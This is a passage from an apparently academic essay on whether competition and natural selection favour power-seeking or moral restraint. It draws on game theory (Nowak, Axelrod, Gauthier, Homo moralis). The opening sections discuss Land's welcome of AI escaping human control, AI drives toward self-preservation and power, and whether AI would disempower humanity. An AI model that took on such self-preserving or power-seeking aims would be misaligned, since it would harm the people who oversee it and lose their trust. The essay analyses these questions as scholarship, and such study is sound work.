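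### An intelligence that only improves itself

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an agent can pursue power for a while and then turn to something else. The philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes the prospect of machines escaping human control, thinks that any goal other than power is a losing one.

Land starts from Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which almost any goal would give an intelligent system, such as the drives to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Most writers treat these drives as means to some further end, but Land wrote that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, 2017). He argued that nature has only ever produced a final goal by exaggerating something that began as a means. Because intelligence is useful for almost everything, he expected an intelligence devoted to improving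 itself to beat one that serves any other goal.

Strategy-stealing suggests that a paperclip maximiser can improve itself for as long as that helps, and make paperclips later. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that defends Land's view as a claim about competition, accepts that an agent could do this. It also accepts the core of the orthogonality thesis, that a brilliant mind could have a trivial goal. But it argues that the agent would have to keep working to preserve its goal. As its understanding of physics changes, it must work out again what counts as a paperclip. It must also go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted, while its rivals accept them.

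This is again the disadvantage Carlsmith associates with value drift, and the essay doesn't estimate its size. Working out what counts as a paperclip might take little effort if the agent does it once, at the end, and until then carries its instructions unopened, as Shulman's probes could. Refusing improvements is potentially a much greater handicap. Land imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Gandhi would fall behind those who accept if he refused, but if he took it and won, he might no longer share his original aims. An agent that doesn't mind what it becomes can take every such pill, a strategy that an agent with values can't safely copy.

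Critics reply that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a safer pill, or first work out what keeping his values would mean. Both take time, so the size of the handicap depends on how often an agent can become much more intelligent only by endangering its goals, which nobody knows.

If competition removes every aim except the most competitive one, it should also remove Land's own aim, intelligence for its own sake. Selection favours intelligence only as far as it helps an agent spread. Thinking uses energy, and ants do very well with tiny brains. An AI that valued intelligence for its own sake would keep improving its mind after this had stopped helping it spread, which would be as wasteful as art was on Alexander's island of rats. A power maximiser would think exactly as much as growth required.

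Defenders of Land point out that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, control far more than ants do. But that advantage came from finding new sources of energy and better ways to use them, and it might shrink once no better technology was left to find. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its thesis, including agents devoted to intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments, and systems that modify themselves yet keep arbitrary goals.

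Land also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, including power. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this idea and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will seek power. The objection doesn't undermine strategy-stealing, which concerns what an agent could do rather than what it would do. Nor does it remove the worry about selection, because even if few agents seek power, those few may end up with most of it.

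### The price of aims and constraints

By Shulman's figures, an agent that wants the distant future to go well gives up almost nothing by wanting it, because that aim can wait. But if the agent copies a ruthless rival in every respect, it will also lie and kill when its rival would, unless it judges that the harm outweighs the gain. The people it meets in the meantime may be no better off for its good intentions. Aims that concern those people, such as keeping them fed and safe, require resources from the start.

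An agent can't put off a constraint in the same way, since planning to be honest after winning means being dishonest until then. How much a constraint handicaps an agent depends on how often it matters. A refusal to use biological weapons might matter in one war or never, although it could be fatal against an enemy willing to use them. A refusal to deceive customers matters in every sale. If deception is profitable, the honest firm grows more slowly every year, and a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would reduce its share from a half to about a quarter in a thousand years. The handicap disappears if honesty brings in enough extra trade to close that gap.

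## When does natural selection reward cooperation and restraint?

When strangers meet at random in the donation game, cooperators lose because defectors receive just as much help but give none. Cooperation can spread if cooperators receive enough extra help to outweigh the cost of giving it. With a benefit *b* of 3 and a cost *c* of 1, their rate of receiving help must exceed the defectors' rate by more than about 33 percentage points. A cooperator who gets help in 80% of meetings does better than a defector who gets it in 40%, but worse than one who gets it in 50%.

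The simplest source of such a margin is assortment, the tendency of like types to meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) use the word more broadly, for any link between being a cooperator and receiving help, and argue that this link underlies all the standard theories of how altruism evolves. Cooperation spreads if cooperators meet only each other and the help they give adds more fitness than they lose by giving it, but it never spreads if every group contains exactly one cooperator.

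### Five routes to cooperation

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the biologist Martin Nowak reviewed five mechanisms that can produce the link and gave a threshold for each that the ratio *b*/*c* must exceed. In the donation game the ratio is 3.

| Mechanism | *b*/*c* must exceed | Meaning of the symbols | Condition when *b*/*c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/*r* | *r*: relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent | *r* above 1/3 |
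| Direct reciprocity | 1/*w* | *w*: the chance that the same two players meet for another round | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/*q* | *q*: the chance of knowing another player's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Networks | *k* | *k*: the average number of neighbours per individual | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: the largest size a group can reach; *m*: the number of groups | *n* less than twice *m* |

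Kin selection works because relatives tend to share genes, including any gene for helping. The condition under which it favours helping is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so in the donation game selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. One model of this has each individual spend a fraction *r* of its meetings with its own type and the rest with random partners. In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75 when *r* is 1/2, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 when all meetings are between strangers.

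Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation between unrelated individuals who meet repeatedly. Nowak derives the condition by comparing players who always defect with players of "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each in every round. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is 90%, games last ten rounds on average, so a tit-for-tat player earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player, while the defector earns 3. If the chance is one in three, games average one and a half rounds and both strategies earn 3.

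With indirect reciprocity, the reward comes from third parties. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. If half of them have heard about a particular defector, the other half still help it, so it averages 1.5 while the cooperators average 2. Indirect reciprocity requires observation, memory and gossip, and Nowak thinks only humans play the game in its full complexity.

In the network model, individuals deal only with their neighbours, and when one dies, the neighbours compete to fill the gap. Cooperators can then form clusters in which they mostly help each other. The condition is demanding enough that a ratio of 3 meets it on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

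Nowak's model of group selection is a version of Darwin's argument about tribes. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each time a group splits, another disappears. With 100 groups of up to 150 members, the benefit-to-cost threshold is 2.5, which is low enough for cooperation to evolve. If the groups can have up to 300 members, the threshold rises to 4, which is too high. Migration raises the threshold by the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime, so one migrant per group would raise 2.5 to 3.5, which is also too high.

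All five mechanisms create a margin between the help cooperators receive and the help defectors receive. Nowak shows that the group model has the same mathematical form as kin selection with a relatedness of *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is 0.4 in the first example and 0.25 in the second. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a cooperator gets help in every round and a defector only in the first, so the margin is *w*. When help depends on reputation, the margin is *q*.

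Reciprocity is hard to start, though. In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round with each partner, and no partner repays it. When the chance of another round is 90%, tit for tat spreads only once it makes up more than about 6% of the population. It could first reach that share among relatives, in network clusters or in small groups.

### Robots that evolved to share

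Hamilton's rule is difficult to test in animals because biologists can rarely measure how much a helpful act lowers the helper's reproductive success or raises the recipient's. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Waibel, Floreano and Keller avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots for which they could set both effects.

The robots, modelled on real ones a few centimetres long, worked in groups of eight, pushing food items to the white wall of an arena. A robot that delivered an item either kept a reward *c* for itself or gave it up so that the other seven could divide a reward *b*. In each robot, a small neural network controlled both the wheels and this choice, and 33 genes set the strengths of its connections. Robots that earned more were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutations.

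Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness (*r*) by putting different proportions of clones in each group. They combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Robots came to share most of their food where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and very little where it was smaller. Where the two were equal, they shared about half, as they had at the start, because neither sharing nor keeping food had an advantage.

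The original rule assumes, among other things, that genes have small and separate effects. It predicted the outcome even though the robots' genes violated this assumption. At least 40% of moderate single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of one mutation often depended on another. Altruism also needed no understanding, since these robots could neither recognise relatives nor remember what others had done.

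The researchers supplied the clones, so we can't infer from the experiment how often conditions that favour sharing arise elsewhere. When the robots in a group were unrelated, they shared almost nothing, even if sharing an item gave the others 100 times as much as the giver lost.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar result for pairs of simulated robots. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help, while those paired with random partners helped less often than they would have by accident. The study argues that game theory makes reciprocity look easier to evolve than it is, because a real animal or robot needs many mutations before it can reciprocate. Nowak's thresholds are therefore minimum requirements, and a population may meet them without ever evolving cooperation.

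### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won the first tournament against 13 others. It also won a second tournament with 63 entries.

Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won by getting many different opponents to cooperate for a long time. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, not envious and easy to understand.

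Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs working again and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. But the mix of programs suited tit for tat unusually well. Entrants knew the results of the first tournament, many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit for tat, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time.

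When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit for tat did not make the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs that researchers had trained by computer. They cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two keep retaliating against each other. Tit for tat fell out of the top ten of the original field when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random. Nowak describes two strategies that cope better. Generous tit for tat cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds in the donation game. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise switches.

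### Extortion

An optimiser without values might try to do better than tit for tat by cooperating just enough to keep its partner cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, surprised specialists by proving that such strategies exist. A player can force its opponent to accept an unfairly small share of the rewards.

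In a long donation game, one strategy of this kind cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. Its victim therefore receives help 60% as often as it gives help. A victim that always cooperates averages 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per round, while the extortioner averages 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the victim cooperates only half the time, both scores halve. The extortioner scores three times as much either way, and the victim can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which also raises the extortioner's.

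However, winning every match is not enough in an evolving population, because a type that spreads meets copies of itself more often. When two of these extortioners meet, they soon stop cooperating and earn nothing from then on. The same happens when an extortioner meets a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat players earn 2 per round with each other, so extortion can't invade a population of them. It can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, where it earns 2.4 per round and they earn 2. Even there, it stops spreading when it reaches a third of the population, because extortioners then meet each other so often that they earn no more than the cooperators.

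In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a related, coercive strategy that sets its opponent's payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 3, this strategy averaged about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which earned 2. But win-stay players earned 3 with each other, while coercive players earned only 2 with each other. Under replicator dynamics, the coercive strategy died out whatever share of the population it started with, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result.

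Coercive players could survive if they recognised each other, cooperated among themselves and exploited everyone else. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to counteract this recognition, for example by imitating the sign the coercive players used.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested strategies like Press and Dyson's in their own tournament. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from that tournament to Axelrod's field, the winner was a generous counterpart to the extortionate strategies, one that takes more of the loss when cooperation breaks down. In evolving populations, generous strategies can replace extortionate ones and then resist invasion. Extortion may still help cooperation get started. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, extortioners in large populations are a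 temporary stage between selfishness and cooperation, because they give their victims a reason to cooperate.

Experiments with people are less reassuring. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous players did. People withheld cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings, and it reduced the extortioners' earnings more. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people knew they were playing a computer and the games were long enough for them to learn, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortioners also earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Extortion fails when victims are willing and able to resist, so it should work best on those who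 would lose too much by refusing.

### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

In a large group, withdrawing cooperation in response to a cheat also hurts everyone who behaved well. Members can instead punish the cheat directly. Suppose obeying a rule means a loss of 1, and ten members each inflict a loss of 0.5 on anyone who breaks it. Breaking the rule then means a loss of 5, so even a values-free optimiser will obey.

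But punishing takes effort and can be dangerous. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers benefit the whole group, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can still sustain cooperation if members also punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are severe enough, this strategy is evolutionarily stable, so once it is common, a few mutants with a different strategy can't spread.

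The phrase "or anything else" applies because the calculation doesn't depend on what the rule requires. The same threats can stabilise sharing food, undergoing a painful initiation or informing on one's neighbours, whether or not the rule benefits the group.

Something else must therefore explain why a group has one rule rather than another. Nowak doesn't count punishment as a sixth mechanism, because evolutionary models of punishment rely on reputation, networks or competition between groups. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, emphasise competition between groups with different customs, which would favour customs that help a group grow or defeat its neighbours. These might include sharing food within the group and raiding neighbouring groups.

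### Those who cannot return a favour

Nowak notes that direct reciprocity works only if both parties can help. If one player in the donation game has nothing to give, the other loses 1 each time it helps and gets nothing back, even if they are certain to meet again. Restraint has the same problem, because an agent that could take 3 from someone who can neither retaliate nor leave gives up 3 each time it refrains. People might one day be in that weak position if AI systems no longer needed anything from them.

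Suppose two agents are equally honest with their trading partners, but only one refuses to exploit the weak. Both get the full benefit of being trusted, and the ruthless one also gets whatever it can take from the weak. If nobody else reacts to how they treat the weak, selection favours the ruthless one, because the mechanisms that make honesty profitable between partners don't reward restraint towards the weak.

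Kin selection protects some of the powerless, such as infants, but only because they are relatives. Competition between groups may favour looking after a sick member who will recover and contribute again. In Nowak's model, a member who will never contribute has the same effect on the group as a defector, because both receive benefits without providing any.

Reputation is more likely to protect the powerless. People give to charities that will never give to them, and Nowak suggests that this earns them a good reputation. Similarly, a shopkeeper who cheats a child may lose the customers who saw it. But this protects the child only if onlookers learn what happened, hold it against the shopkeeper and have business to take elsewhere. Onlookers must also be able to tell people who can't help from people who won't, but in the simplest model of reputation, someone too poor to help anyone looks the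 same as a defector.

The strong could also agree to punish anyone who harms the weak. By Boyd and Richerson's reasoning, such a rule could last indefinitely once established, but so could a rule that punished anyone who refused to help rob the weak.

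## Why would selection produce a conscience and not just a good calculator?

A values-free optimiser can play tit for tat, protect its reputation and obey any rule that others enforce without having a conscience, as long as it estimates the consequences well. Elster (2005) points out that self-interested people who look far enough ahead may cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour whether anyone has other motives. Most of the routes to cooperation therefore explain why selection might favour agents that behave well when it benefits them, but they don't explain moral constraints, which apply even when good behaviour brings the agent no benefit.

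A scruple might seem like something that can only hurt an agent, because it changes what the agent does only when it conflicts with a correct calculation, and an agent that follows it then gets less than it could have had.

This argument leaves out what happens in the last round of a repeated game. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, compares a plain maximiser with an agent that keeps agreements for their own sake. Both may play tit for tat, but only the agent that keeps agreements still cooperates in the final round. Suppose two players know that they will play the donation game exactly ten times. An egoist will not give in round ten, because the other player will have no chance to retaliate. If both players know this, neither has a reason to give in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two egoists who reason this way earn nothing,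 while two agents that keep their agreements, and know this about each other, earn 20 each. Each of them passes up a gain of 1 in the last round, but they could cooperate in the first nine only because each could count on the other to cooperate in the last.

### The commitment problem

The economist Robert Frank calls this kind of difficulty the commitment problem. As Prospect magazine explains it, a person may have to resist a short-term temptation to get the long-term rewards of cooperation, and must also convince others that they will keep resisting.

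Suppose a shop owner wants someone to run a branch in a distant town, where she can't check the accounts. If the manager is honest, they each gain 2. If he steals, he gains 3 and she loses 1. If she hires nobody, both get 0. A candidate who calculates will promise to be honest, but once hired he would gain more by stealing, so an owner who understands him won't hire him. A candidate who could not bring himself to steal gets the job and gains 2. The calculating candidate gets 0 because he would be able to steal.

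Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used blushing as his example. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but where people need to trust each other, "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher". His 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, extended the idea to emotions in general. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises two of the cases. Guilt discourages people from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it. Anger makes them punish a cheat even when, by the same sort of calculation, punishment isn't worthwhile.

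The benefit comes entirely from how other people react. If the shop owner can't tell an honest candidate from a thief, the honest one gets no more job offers than the thief and earns less in the job.

Anger also shows that the argument covers more than morality. A farmer who will spend a week hunting down whoever stole his chicken loses money on the hunt, but thieves who know this about him leave his chickens alone. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give a business example. When rival firms decide how much to produce and know how each other's managers are paid, a firm can make more profit by rewarding its manager for sales as well as profit. The rivals expect this manager to produce a lot, so they produce less themselves. Wanting to sell as much as possible isn't a moral value, and Alger and Weibull add that even spite can be an advantage if others know about it. So Frank's argument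 explains why selection could produce agents that don't calculate every case, but they might be vengeful or reckless as well as honest.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that a self-interested agent has reason to become one that keeps its agreements. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) sets out the argument. A "straightforward maximiser" keeps an agreement only if keeping it has the best expected result. A "constrained maximiser" keeps one whenever it expects to do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated.

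This constraint is real but conditional. In the donation game, everyone gets 0 if nobody cooperates. If the chance that the other player gives is *x*, then the expected payoff from giving is 2*x* − (1 − *x*), which is above 0 when *x* is more than a third. A constrained maximiser therefore gives when it thinks *x* is above that threshold. A straightforward maximiser never gives, and a constrained maximiser doesn't either when it recognises that it is facing one.

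If everyone can see everyone else's type, constrained maximisers never do worse than straightforward maximisers. When constrained maximisers make up half of the population, they earn 2 from each other and nothing from the rest, for an average of 1, while straightforward maximisers earn 0.

Gauthier knew that people are not so easy to read, and he also considered agents whose types are only partly visible. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it. All other meetings end with both players keeping. With half the population of each type:

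- a constrained maximiser averages ½ × 2*p* − ½ × *q* = *p* − 0.5*q*
- a straightforward maximiser averages ½ × 3*q* = 1.5*q*

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if *p* is more than twice *q*. Being somewhat better than chance at telling each other from cheats isn't enough. If they cooperate in 60% of their meetings with each other, and cheats succeed in 40% of theirs, the cheats earn 0.6 and the constrained maximisers 0.4.

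The required ratio of *p* to *q* also depends on how common constrained maximisers are. When they make up 90% of the population, *p* needs to be only about 1.6 times *q*. At 10% it must be more than six times *q*, and at 1% more than 51 times. Like tit for tat, this sort of conscience has trouble spreading among strangers when it is rare.

People have some ability to read each other. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, review several experiments. In one, people who talked for half an hour, or even ten minutes, before a single prisoner's dilemma became substantially better at predicting who would cooperate. In another, viewers could distinguish altruists from other people in videos of them telling the story of Little Red Riding Hood. These results support Frank's basic assumption, but we can't infer from them whether *p* was more than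 twice *q* in the groups in which humans evolved.

One of several objections philosophers have raised to Gauthier's argument applies even if types are fully visible. Two constrained maximisers may each be willing to cooperate if the other will, but since both are waiting for a reason to expect cooperation, neither may ever get one. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, who suggested that constrained maximisers should look for a separate trait, such as a readiness to return a favour when the other player has moved first. An agent with that trait can cooperate with anyone else who has it.

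Another objection is that a rational agent who had chosen to be constrained would still see, when the time came, that it could gain more by breaking the agreement. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population of rational choosers. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory also depends on constrained maximisation, and that critics' objections to that concept are devastating.

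These objections matter less if the question is what selection would produce. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping one's word is rational, but selection can produce a creature that keeps its word whether or not doing so is rational, just as it can produce one that blushes. Franssen considers a population of simple rule-followers a limitation, but many evolving populations fit that description reasonably well. Agents would still need to recognise each other, however.

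### Danielson's programs

The philosopher Peter Danielson built agents like Gauthier's as computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he had them play prisoner's dilemmas and other games in which they could inspect each other's decision rules. Programming the agents tested whether their rules were precise enough to run and let him add competitors that Gauthier had not considered.

The most successful newcomer in the prisoner's dilemma was the "reciprocal cooperator". A conditional cooperator, which is close to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, gives to anyone who will give in return. A reciprocal cooperator also requires that its own gift be necessary. If the other program would give anyway, it keeps. The donation game shows the effect of this, with equal numbers of four types that can all read each other perfectly:

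| Payoff to | against unconditional cooperator | against conditional cooperator | against reciprocal cooperator | against defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Reciprocal cooperators beat defectors, so an unconstrained calculator does not win. Reciprocal cooperators also beat conditional cooperators, but only because they exploit agents that are too trusting to defend themselves.

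That advantage disappears once the unconditional cooperators have died out, because conditional and reciprocal cooperators then earn the same. But conditional cooperators, the gentler kind, may be less safe in the long run. Unconditional cooperators do just as well among them and can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting them first. The scruple that does best in this test is therefore a refusal to cheat those who would otherwise have withheld their cooperation, and it does not protect anyone who would have cooperated regardless.

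Danielson's programs could inspect each other much more thoroughly than people ever can, though AI agents that can read each other's code might come close.

### When preferences evolve

Economists study a more general version of the question, in which selection acts on what agents want. Alger and Weibull credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with pioneering this "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. In these models, agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how well each type of agent reproduces. For example, someone may keep a promise because breaking it would feel terrible, but only the money or food they gain by keeping it affects their reproductive success.

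Suppose everyone in a population gets a warm feeling, worth 1 to them, when they and their partner both give. Giving to a partner who gives is then worth as much to them as keeping (2 + 1 = 3), and we can assume they give. If preferences are visible, they give to each other and earn 2 each, but they keep when they meet a selfish mutant, which then earns 0. If preferences are hidden, they can't identify the mutant, so it earns 3 in every meeting and spreads.

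According to Avataneo and colleagues, several studies, including Güth and Yaari's and a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed that selection can favour preferences for something other than one's own payoff when players can see each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues also found that visible preferences are stable only if they let the population reach its highest total payoff. Visible selfishness is therefore unstable in the donation game, because mutants that gave only to each other would earn more than the selfish majority.

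Selection leads back to selfish behaviour when nobody can see anyone else's preferences and partners meet at random. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed this in 2001, and Dekel and colleagues confirmed it.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. Avataneo and colleagues consider players who usually, but not always, see each other's preferences. If either both players in a meeting see or neither does, some moral preferences remain stable in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player may see while the other doesn't, even a little uncertainty about who can see whom leaves no preferences stable in that game, including selfish ones.

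### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull asked what happens if preferences are completely hidden but like types tend to meet. They allowed almost any preferences to compete, including altruism, spite and a dislike of inequality. The winner was a mixture of selfishness and a principle similar to Immanuel Kant's, that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. They called an agent with this mixture *Homo moralis*. It maximises

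(1 − *k*) × its own payoff + *k* × the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does,

where *k* is its degree of morality, from 0 for a pure egoist to 1 for a pure Kantian.

In the donation game, giving lowers an agent's own payoff by *c*, whatever the other player does. If both players gave, each would gain *b* − *c*. The agent therefore gives if *k*(*b* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *k*)*c*, which simplifies to *k* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it gives when *k* is above one third.

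For example, an agent with *k* = 1/2 that faces a defector values giving at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5 and keeping at 0, so it gives even though it will lose 1. An agent with *k* = 1/5 values giving at −0.4 and keeps. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, *Homo moralis* doesn't need to form any opinion about its partner in this game.

Such an agent would be easy to exploit in a population that mixed at random, but it survives when assortment is high enough. Alger and Weibull measure assortment as the difference between a common type's chance of meeting the common type and a mutant's chance of doing so. If this is ½, a rare mutant meets its own type half the time and the common type the other half. Its average payoff is then ½ × (what its behaviour earns against the common type) + ½ × (what its behaviour earns against itself). *Homo moralis* with *k* = ½ already maximises this formula, so when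 it is the common type, no mutant can gain by behaving differently. The same holds for any level of assortment, so selection favours a *k* equal to that level.

If children each take their values from one parent at random, through genes or upbringing, assortment between siblings is ½, and they would give in the donation game. Alger and Weibull's business example is a class of 100 students, of whom a new ethics course influences 40 on average. If graduates choose a classmate as their business partner half the time, assortment is about 0.2. That is too low for them to give in the donation game, but they would give if the benefit were more than five times the cost. When people meet at random, assortment is 0 and the egoist wins, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo.

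The condition for giving is the same as Hamilton's rule, with assortment in place of relatedness. In the donation game alone, a conscience adds nothing to an inherited habit of helping, since every *k* above a third leads to the same behaviour. But a conscience is a general principle, so it can also handle other games. Alger and Weibull found that the best *k* depends on who meets whom and not on the payoffs, so one degree of morality would guide an agent through many different situations with the same sort of partner.

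The best degree of morality varies with the type of partner. If people can tell family from business contacts, Alger and Weibull's model predicts that the same person will be highly moral at home and nearly selfish in the market. If they can recognise group membership, the simplest version of the model predicts some morality within the group and none towards outsiders, which resembles Darwin's argument about tribes in mathematical form.

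The model gives some support for helping people who can't repay. Suppose chance makes one of two people rich and the other poor, each with equal probability, and the rich one may share. If fitness rises by the same amount with each doubling of wealth, and the rich person has 9 units of wealth and the poor person 1, then *Homo moralis* shares whenever *k* is above 1/9. With *k* = 1/2 it gives about 2.3 units, and with *k* = 1 it gives 4, which leaves them equal. But the result depends on the giver having been just as likely to be poor, so it doesn't extend to a group that is always powerful dealing with one that is always weak.

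A moral agent is also not always the most useful partner. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people earn something only if they choose different options. Whoever takes the first option then gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everyone takes the first option, everyone earns 0. A Kantian visitor chooses at random, because that would be best if both players did it, so each host earns 1 on average. A selfish visitor takes the second option to earn 1, so each host earns 2.

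Critics have also questioned whether *Homo moralis* would evolve so reliably. Avataneo and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Jonathan Newton, who showed that the result may fail if assortment can evolve. They also cite 2020 work by Aslihan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen, which found that altruism does as well as Kantian morality, or better, when the model allows a wider range of equilibria. Newton's criticism seems more serious for the handicap question, because if selfish agents can seek out the places where moral agents meet, the assortment that protected morality declines.

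### When morality overrides everything else

Avataneo and colleagues also asked how strong a stable morality can be. They used the five "moral foundations" identified by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They modelled each as a bonus that agents feel on top of their material payoffs. In the main model, agents can see each other's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, every foundation except authority can be stable, but only if the bonus for mutual cooperation exactly equals the extra material payoff from cheating a cooperator. In the donation game, cheating a cooperator gives a payoff of 3 and mutual cooperation gives 2, so the bonus must be 1.

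Agents cheat each other if the bonus is below 1 and are too forgiving if it is above 1. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 and a mutant appears that gives 70% of the time. A moral agent that meets it values giving at 0.7 × 3.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.15 and keeping at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so it gives. The mutant then averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, more than the 2 that moral agents earn from each other, and it spreads. With a bonus of 1, the moral agent would value giving at only 1.8, less than the 2.1 for keeping, so it would refuse to give.

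Avataneo and colleagues use the term "moral overdrive" for a morality that stays stable however strong it becomes, even when it completely outweighs material payoffs. Each of the five moral foundations can do this in some game. But they proved that no such morality raises the population's payoff above what selfish play would achieve. An overwhelming conscience does no harm in games where selfish play already leads to the best outcome, because there is nothing to correct. Where a conscience would help, mutants that cheat a little can invade if that conscience overrides everything else.

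The theorem counts against absolute scruples, but it covers only symmetric games in which two players move at the same time, mostly with two options each. The overly moral agent loses because it must decide before it knows whether its partner will cheat. If the partner moved first, the agent could have an unlimited aversion to cheating anyone who had already paid, and a mutant that sometimes failed to pay would gain nothing. An absolute refusal to betray people who have kept their side of a bargain may therefore be safer than an absolute refusal to defend oneself.

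### Mimics and perfect calculators

If honest people get better offers, cheats benefit from looking honest. Frank answers that some signals, such as blushing, are hard to control. But selection would favour any cheat that could control them, and each improvement in faking raises *q* in Gauthier's calculation. Alger and Weibull leave mimicry out of their model, since their agents neither choose partners nor observe anything about them.

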